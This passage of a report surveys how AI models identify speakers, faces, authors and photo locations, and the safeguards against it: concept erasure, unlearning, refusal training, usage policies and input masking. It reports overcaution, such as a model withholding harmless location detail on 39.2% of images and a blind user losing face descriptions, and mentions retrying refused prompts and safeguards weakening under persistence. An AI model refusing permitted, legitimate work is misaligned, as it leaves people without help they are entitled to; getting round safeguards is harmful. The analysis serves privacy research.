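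The guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the erasure. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested the erasure on new speakers. They calculated it for HuBERT from 40 people, then trained and tested a linear probe on 40 others, using single positions of about 20 milliseconds. The erasure lowered the probe's accuracy from 79.9% to 54.4%. When they calculated the erasure from the probe's own training data, accuracy fell to 2.7%, the same as guessing, so using the same data for both steps would have made the erasure look complete.

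Calculating the erasure from 1,172 people worked better, especially when Naowarat and colleagues removed more directions.

| Directions removed, out of 768 | Speaker accuracy | Error rate on speech sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 12.2% |
| 40 | 39.7% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| 300 | 11.3% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 700 | 3.7% | 36.6% |

Even with 500 directions removed, the probe identified speakers correctly about two and a half times as often as guessing would. Combining the positions in a whole clip would probably raise its accuracy. But the probe was trained on other moments in the same people's recordings, so some of its remaining accuracy may have come from the sound of the microphone.

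### Subtracting a description of the speaker

Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues (2025), in *Eta-WavLM*, estimate how much of each representation the speaker accounts for and subtract it. They assume that a representation x is the sum of a part that depends on the speaker and a remainder η:

x = f(d) + η

Here d is a description of the voice from ECAPA-TDNN, the speaker-recognition network, compressed from 192 numbers to 128. If f is linear, the equation becomes:

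x = Aᵀd + b + η

The matrix A and the vector b are unknown. To estimate them, the researchers took 100 random positions from each recording in a collection of nearly 1,000 hours of audiobooks. Let the rows of a matrix X be the representations at these positions. Let the rows of D be the matching voice descriptions, each followed by a 1, and let B be A with bᵀ added as its last row. The best B is the one that makes the remainders smallest, so it minimises ‖X − DB‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives:

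Dᵀ(X − DB) = 0, and therefore B = (DᵀD)⁻¹DᵀX

For a new recording, the edited representation is η = x − Aᵀd − b. The condition Dᵀ(X − DB) = 0 means that the remainders are uncorrelated with every number in the voice description over the data used for the fit. LEACE imposes the same condition, but normally with speaker labels instead of voice descriptions.

Because the voice description is the same for a whole recording, the method subtracts the same numbers from every position, and the differences between positions do not change (η₁ − η₂ = x₁ − x₂). If the way a speaker moves from one sound to the next helps to identify them, the method does not remove that information.

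Ruggiero and colleagues applied the method to layer 15 of WavLM's large version and tested it on ten people who were not in the data used to calculate A and b. A classifier picked the right speaker 82.3% of the time from the original representations and 55.7% from the edited ones. Guessing would give about 10%, and the researchers acknowledge that traces of the speaker remain. More speaker information may remain than this classifier detected. Chiu and colleagues identified more than 1,300 speakers with 98.7% accuracy from an early layer of the same model, so 82.3% for ten speakers suggests that the classifier was weak, that layer 15 contains less speaker information, or both.

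The subtraction can remove only what the voice description captures. With descriptions from another network, Resemblyzer, the classifier's accuracy was still 65.9%.

To measure how removing speaker information affected the main task, Ruggiero and colleagues used voice conversion, which changes the speaker's voice but should keep the words. A speech recogniser got 3.2% of the words wrong in the source recordings. In speech converted to one target voice, it got 4.6% wrong with the original representations and 3.8% with the edited ones. Listeners also rated the edited version slightly higher, so removing speaker information again improved the main task.

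LEACE and Eta-WavLM edit a model's representations after the model has computed them. WavLM's weights are public, so anyone who has a recording can compute the unedited representations. These methods protect people only when an organisation shares the edited representations and keeps the recordings private.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two speakers can have the same average representation and still be easy to tell apart. For example, one number in the representation might be +1 for half of speaker A's clips, −1 for the other half, and 0 for all of speaker B's. The number averages 0 for both speakers, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns to ignore it, but a probe that squares it can identify the speaker in every clip.

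*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from four models' representations of face images. The models included CLIP and DINOv2. The score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing gives 50%. After erasure, a linear probe scored exactly 50% on the data used to calculate the erasure and 54% to 55% on new people, while a small nonlinear network scored 86% to 90% on new people. The paper did not test identity, but LEACE works the same way whether the labels are attributes or names.

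Some methods are designed to defeat nonlinear probes too. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier correctly predicted an attribute with two values 88.0% of the time before erasure and 84.5% after LEACE. Two nonlinear methods cut this to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and lowered accuracy on the main task from 75.8% to 73.9%.

Such results may not hold against other attackers. Belrose and colleagues note that methods designed to defeat one family of nonlinear classifiers have worked poorly against others. They suspect that no method can stop every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated.

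### Whether overlearning is intrinsic

Song and Shmatikov conclude from their censoring results that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks. A model may be unable to do the task without general low-level features, and those features may be enough to identify people. They suggest, for example, that there may be no set of features that reveals the gender of a face without also revealing race or identity. Their gender and identity models have similar lower layers, which is consistent with this.

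A representation that reveals the gender of a face always reveals something about identity, because knowing the gender rules out about half of the candidates. The realistic goal is a representation that reveals no more about identity than the task's label does.

But the claim goes too far if it covers every layer and every task. A gender classifier needs to output only one bit, which can't single out one person among 500. The last layer of a model with one narrow task could therefore reveal almost nothing else. Song and Shmatikov came close to this on scenes, where the mutual-information method held the attacker's accuracy to 3.10% after de-censoring and lowered main-task accuracy by only 1.6 points. Removing identity is harder in earlier layers and in general-purpose models, whose representations have to serve many tasks.

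Later work on speech also shows that reducing identity information need not harm the task. ContentVec and Eta-WavLM did better on tasks that depend on words, and Naowarat and colleagues removed 300 directions from HuBERT's representations while adding fewer than 2 errors per 100 speech sounds. But they could not remove all the linear speaker information without making speech sounds much harder to recognize. Developers can evidently make identification much harder with only a modest loss in performance, but none of these studies produced a generally useful representation that prevents a strong new probe from identifying people.

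### How to judge a removal

After the removal, a tester should train new probes, including at least one that is more powerful than any adversary or classifier the developer used. The tester should also run the same probes on the original representations. Otherwise, a change in the attack can be mistaken for an effect of the removal, as it was with the face model.

A test of identity removal should exclude people whose data was used to calculate the removal. It should include both classification, with samples from new sessions, and matching samples from strangers, since results on one don't reliably predict results on the other.

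If the developer plans to release the weights, the tester should repeat the probes on several layers and try fine-tuning the model on a small set of labelled people. The table shows how far the main experiments met these conditions.

| Experiment | Probe trained after removal | New people | Identity test | Several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial censoring | Nonlinear | No | Classification | Yes |
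| Confusion loss | None | Yes | Matching | No |
| LEACE on HuBERT | Linear only | Yes | Classification | Yes |
| LEACE on faces | Linear and nonlinear | Yes | None, attributes only | No |
| Eta-WavLM | One simple classifier | Yes | Classification | No |

How much erasure harms the main task depends on the classifier that will use the representations. He and colleagues also used LEACE to hide chest tubes, a sign of past treatment, in X-ray representations meant for detecting collapsed lungs. Most patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, so the erasure also removed some of the evidence for the diagnosis. The diagnostic score fell from 91% to 73% for a linear classifier, but only from 92% to 90% for a small nonlinear network. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still rank those with a tube above those without one 77% of the time.

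The same problem could arise with voices. If a few speakers supply most of the angry clips in a collection, removing information about speaker identity will also remove some information about anger. Testers should therefore check whether the labels for the main task differ between people in the data before they blame the removal method for a loss of accuracy.

### Unlearning in language models

Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made a language model unlearn the ability to recognise authors. It is less clear whether anyone has tried this with the ability to recognise places.

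Some research with similar names addresses different problems. Language-model researchers often test unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) tests the removal of facts about one or ten of these authors and checks what the model still knows about the rest. A model could forget where a writer was born and still recognise the writer's style. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) covers speaker unlearning in a system that generates speech. As the system runs, the method subtracts the part of the system's internal activations that points towards a particular person's voice. This is meant to prevent the system from imitating the voice and does not address recognition.

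Desai and colleagues state that writing cannot be deleted from existing weights, and give this as one reason defences against author identification are limited. They did not test any unlearning method, so their claim describes current practice and doesn't prove that unlearning is impossible.

Unlearning might work better for stored associations than for general features. The link between a style and a name concerns one person, so a developer could try to target it. A general sensitivity to style helps a model predict the next word, so removing it would probably make those predictions worse. Even if a model forgot a writer's name, it could still compare an unsigned text with samples a user put in the prompt. Places are a further difficulty because many users want a model to know what a town looks like.

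To test author unlearning, a developer could give the model unsigned texts by the people concerned, excluding any used in the unlearning, and compare its answers about who wrote them before and after. The test should use maximum reasoning effort. It should also include other writers of similar prominence, to show whether the model has lost the ability to identify particular people or has become worse at identifying anyone. A short round of fine-tuning on unrelated texts would then show whether the model can name the targeted people again.

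## Refusals and altered inputs as safeguards

Developers of chat models usually suppress identification instead of trying to remove it. They set rules for customers and train the model to decline certain requests, but the ability stays in the model's weights.

In refusal training, a part of fine-tuning, the developer gives the model requests such as "Who is this woman?" with example answers that decline, and rates replies that decline above replies that give a name. This makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests, but it may do little to weaken the link between a face and a name, because the model can learn to decline without losing it.

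Safeguards can still have a large effect on a model's answers. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o refused to identify a speaker by voice in 98% of the cases where it should have refused, up from 83% in an earlier version.

### What the companies prohibit

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude refuses to name people in images. The guide applies to all current Claude models, including Fable 5.2.

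Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from identifying or locating people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. Asking who wrote an unsigned review is therefore not a breach in itself. Journalism, content moderation and authorised security research are exempt if they don't serve one of the banned purposes. The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

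A model can't apply such a rule reliably, because it often receives only the text and the question. An editor and a stalker looking for the author of the same uncredited essay could send identical prompts. Anthropic can look for patterns across a customer's requests, but by then the model may already have named the author.

The same policy bans facial recognition. It also bans tracking people by their biometrics, presumably including their voices, without their consent. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our Usage Policy* (2026) extends the ban to agents that use facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites. Without that rule, a customer could have Claude submit a photograph to a face-search site instead of having Claude name the person directly.

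OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also prohibit customers from collecting, profiling or distributing people's private information without authorisation. The policies have no specific rule on identifying authors or working out where photographs were taken, so the general privacy rule has to cover both. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* notes that the Act forbids building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV footage.

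Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, barred customers from using biometrics without legally required consent and from tracking people without their consent. In an informal 2025 test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash named two well-known people in a street photograph, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined.

Some of these rules also restrict auditors. OpenAI prohibits unsolicited safety testing, and Anthropic prohibits deliberately bypassing its safeguards without authorisation. An auditor who plans to retry refused samples with different wording should get the company's permission first.

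### How often models refuse to name authors

Models seldom refuse to say who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models they tested, but on fewer than 2% of documents when accessed through the API. Most of these refusals concerned journal reviews. Some of the refusals occurred because Anthropic's service blocked the response, which happened to Fable 5.2 on 20 journal reviews, three Reddit comments and one paper.

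Models more often analysed a text and then concluded that the author was "anonymous". Fable 5.2 did this 151 times, usually because it found too little evidence. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. Counting all 162 as refusals would overstate the safeguard's effect.

As noted earlier, Fable 5.2 left far more Reddit comments unanswered through Claude Code than through the programming interface. The table gives the counts.

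| How the researchers reached Fable 5.2 | Reddit comments | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,258 | 323 (25.7%) |
| Programming interface | 1,258 | 14 (1.1%) |

The model was the same, so the difference probably comes from the system around it. Claude Code may add instructions that make the model more cautious, for example, or the two routes may have different filters. In either case, much of the safeguard seems to be separate from the model's weights.

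Anthropic could therefore probably make refusals more common without retraining the model. An auditor also can't assume that one product's refusal rate applies to another. Someone who tested only Claude Code would conclude that Fable 5.2 often protects pseudonymous users, while another company's app built on the API might hardly ever refuse. With an open model such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whoever runs the model chooses the instructions and filters.

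Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publication. They suggest more frequent refusals as one way to reduce the risk. This seems feasible based on their Claude Code figures, although the model still answered for about three-quarters of the comments.

### Refusing only when the context calls for it

A developer can also train a model to vary how much it reveals according to what a photograph shows. A tourist posing at the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas probably doesn't mind if others know where that is, but a protester in the background of someone else's picture may mind a great deal.

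*Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow contextual integrity when they disclose where an image was taken. Contextual integrity is the idea that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. The paper's benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, has 1,200 images from public collections. A model picked out images with sensitive features, such as people, political events or private spaces, and the researchers then checked the selection by hand. In about 61% of the final images, the main sensitive feature is someone who appears incidentally, in the background or foreground.

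Human annotators answered seven questions about each image. The first six included whether the place is recognisable, whether the photographer meant to show it, and whether a face is visible. The last was how much a model should reveal: nothing specific, the country or city, or the exact location. Under the guidelines, a model should withhold the location in several cases, including photographs of children and politically sensitive events. Two people independently labelled 200 images, and their agreement on the last question was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

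The researchers gave each of 14 models the same questions with a summary of the guidelines, and separately asked it where the photograph was taken. For the location question, another model classified how specific each answer was. Its classifications matched human judgement on about 96% of a sample of 640 answers.

The table shows the results for the plain question for six of the models. The last column covers only images whose location the annotators thought a model should withhold.

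| Model | Right level of detail | Too much | Too little | Revealed a location it should have withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 43.2% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 67.5% |

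Every model chose the right level for fewer than half of the images, and random choice would be right for a third. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the first two rows) were right about equally often, but o3 usually erred by revealing too much and Claude by revealing too little.

Claude's caution made it less useful. The best measure of this is the 39.2% of images on which it revealed too little. Claude also placed only 10.1% of the photographs within 1 km, compared with 28.7% for GPT-5, but that gap exaggerates the loss because it includes photographs whose location a model should withhold.

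Some models could apply the norms better than their ordinary answers suggested. Given the guidelines and a list of options, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 chose the right level for 66.6% and 64.7% of images. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better in this format, and several open models did much worse. Showing GPT-5 three similar images with suitable answers also cut its rate of revealing too much by 24.9%, so a developer could improve a product's behaviour without retraining the model.

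The models tended to be somewhat more careful when a face was visible, but much less so than the annotators. When no face was visible, the five models that the researchers examined more closely more often revealed too little than too much. They were therefore too open about sensitive pictures and too guarded about harmless ones. Such safeguards also tend to weaken when a user persists or deliberately tries to get round them.

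The annotators had to guess what each photographer intended, so their labels reflect general norms more than the wishes of the people involved. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so an auditor should rerun the benchmark on current models before drawing conclusions about them.

### What blanket refusal costs

Refusing every request is simpler than judging the context, but it also blocks people with good reasons to ask. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* describes an example from 2023. Be My Eyes, an app that describes a blind user's surroundings, was testing OpenAI's image model. One blind user, Mosen, found that the app had stopped describing people's faces, with a message that it had obscured them for privacy. He felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

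That safeguard blocked identification, but it also blocked descriptions of a person's expression or hair colour. Such descriptions don't name the person, although they may help someone who already has a short list of candidates to identify them. A narrower design would describe strangers without naming them, and would match faces only against photographs of friends and relatives who had agreed to it.

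Journalists need to find out where a photograph was taken to check whether its caption is true. They may also want to know whether several anonymous accounts belong to one person. Anthropic's exemption for journalism helps only if the model answers, and the model can't check who is asking. Anthropic already lets customers apply for adjusted safeguards for some other sensitive work, with programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case. Either company could offer news organisations something similar, but freelancers might find it harder to qualify.

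Naming an author can also benefit them. Someone who finds an uncredited story may want to credit the writer, ask permission to reprint it or report plagiarism. A developer could let a model name writers of published fiction but have it decline to name reviewers and pseudonymous commenters. The type of text is often obvious, so a model could apply this rule more easily than a rule that depends on the user's motives. It would still make mistakes, because some people publish fiction under a pseudonym to protect themselves.

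### Rewriting a text

People who don't want to rely on a developer can change what they publish. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to identify while keeping the meaning the same. They made two versions of each text, then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors.

| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers' reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
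| Journal reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting protected the six researchers best, but even there the models still named the right person for about one review in seven.

Rewriting the stories gave well-known writers little protection from being identified. Opus 5.5 rated itself very familiar with the writers of 34 stories. It named the writer for 32 of these stories when given the originals, and for an average of 27.5 when given the rewritten versions.

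These figures probably overstate the protection. This test did not include Fable 5.2, the best model at naming authors, and the models it did include were not using their highest reasoning effort. On the other hand, the rewriting prompt required Argon to keep the content, so a writer could get more protection by also removing self-citations, job details and references to an unusual speciality, although they would have to leave out some of what they wanted to say.

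Rewritten text may also look AI-generated. In a separate test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 detected AI prose in 81.2% of documents where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the text. A reviewer who uses AI to stay anonymous could therefore get into trouble at a journal that bans AI-written reviews. An online rewriting service also receives the original text. Writers can avoid sharing it by running an open model on their own computer.

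### Hiding clues in a photograph

Deleting the GPS tag from a photograph doesn't stop a model from working out the location from the picture. Anthropic notes that Claude never receives an image's metadata. Deleting the tag is still worthwhile because other people who download the file may be able to read it.

Covering visible clues should protect users more. Yang and colleagues mention a 2024 platform that helps users automatically remove or obscure such clues before posting a picture. Signs and other writing are obvious things to cover first, since they seem to help models a lot.

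Masking one clue in a photograph may not be enough to hide where it was taken. Suppose the photograph could come from any of 10,000 streets. A shop sign fits 1 street in 1,000, the style of the houses fits 1 in 20, and the hills behind them fit 1 in 10. If the clues are independent, the sign and the houses together are enough to pick out a single street. Covering the sign hides the exact street, but the houses and hills still narrow the choice to about 50 streets (10,000 / 200), which may be enough to reveal the part of town.

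People also overlook clues. VLM-GeoPrivacy includes photographs chosen for background details such as a small street sign or a number plate. Posting a smaller copy of a picture can make such details unreadable, but it won't hide a distinctive skyline. Someone who wants to be safe may have to crop out nearly everything except the subject.

Blurring faces isn't enough to protect the people in a picture either, because a model can still match them by their clothes and build.

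### Disguising a voice

Voice anonymisation replaces the speaker's voice while trying to preserve the words. A typical system separates a recording into the words, the pitch and a description of the voice, then generates new audio using a different voice description. Changing only the pitch is unlikely to conceal the speaker's identity.

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of research competitions, has measured both privacy and intelligibility. The privacy score is the equal error rate of a speaker-recognition system that tries to match altered recordings to speakers, so a higher rate means better protection and 50% is ideal. In the strongest tests, the attacker can train that system on speech altered by the same anonymiser, much as testers train new probes after a removal. The intelligibility score is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong.

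Voice conversion can change a speaker's voice while preserving the words well, as it did in Ruggiero and colleagues' experiment. But a low word error rate doesn't mean the speaker is unrecognisable, because rhythm, accent and pronunciation may remain. A system that removes those too may remove emotion or make the speech sound unnatural. Even then, the speaker's choice of words stays the same, so a transcript could help a language model guess who is talking.

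### Comparing the safeguards

A developer's refusals protect people who have never heard of the model, including bystanders in other people's photographs, but only when someone uses that developer's products. Altering material before publishing it offers some protection against any model, but people can only do this with material they control.

| Safeguard | What it protects | Against whom | Main cost |
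|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | People whom a customer might target | Customers who follow the rules or fear losing access | Legitimate users may be unsure what they can do |
| Refusal training | Identities in the kinds of request the training covers | Most ordinary users of the model | Blocks some accessibility, journalism and crediting of authors |
| Product instructions and filters | The same, within one product | Users of that product | The same, with protection that varies between products |
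| Disclosure that depends on context | Locations of sensitive photographs | Most ordinary users | Mistakes in both directions |
| AI rewriting | Writing style | Readers of the new text, whatever model they use | Loses the writer's own voice and may look AI-written |
| Masking a photograph | Exact location | Anyone who sees only the edited picture | Loses detail, and finding every clue takes effort |
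| Voice anonymisation | Sound of the voice | Anyone who has only the altered recording | May lose emotion and naturalness |
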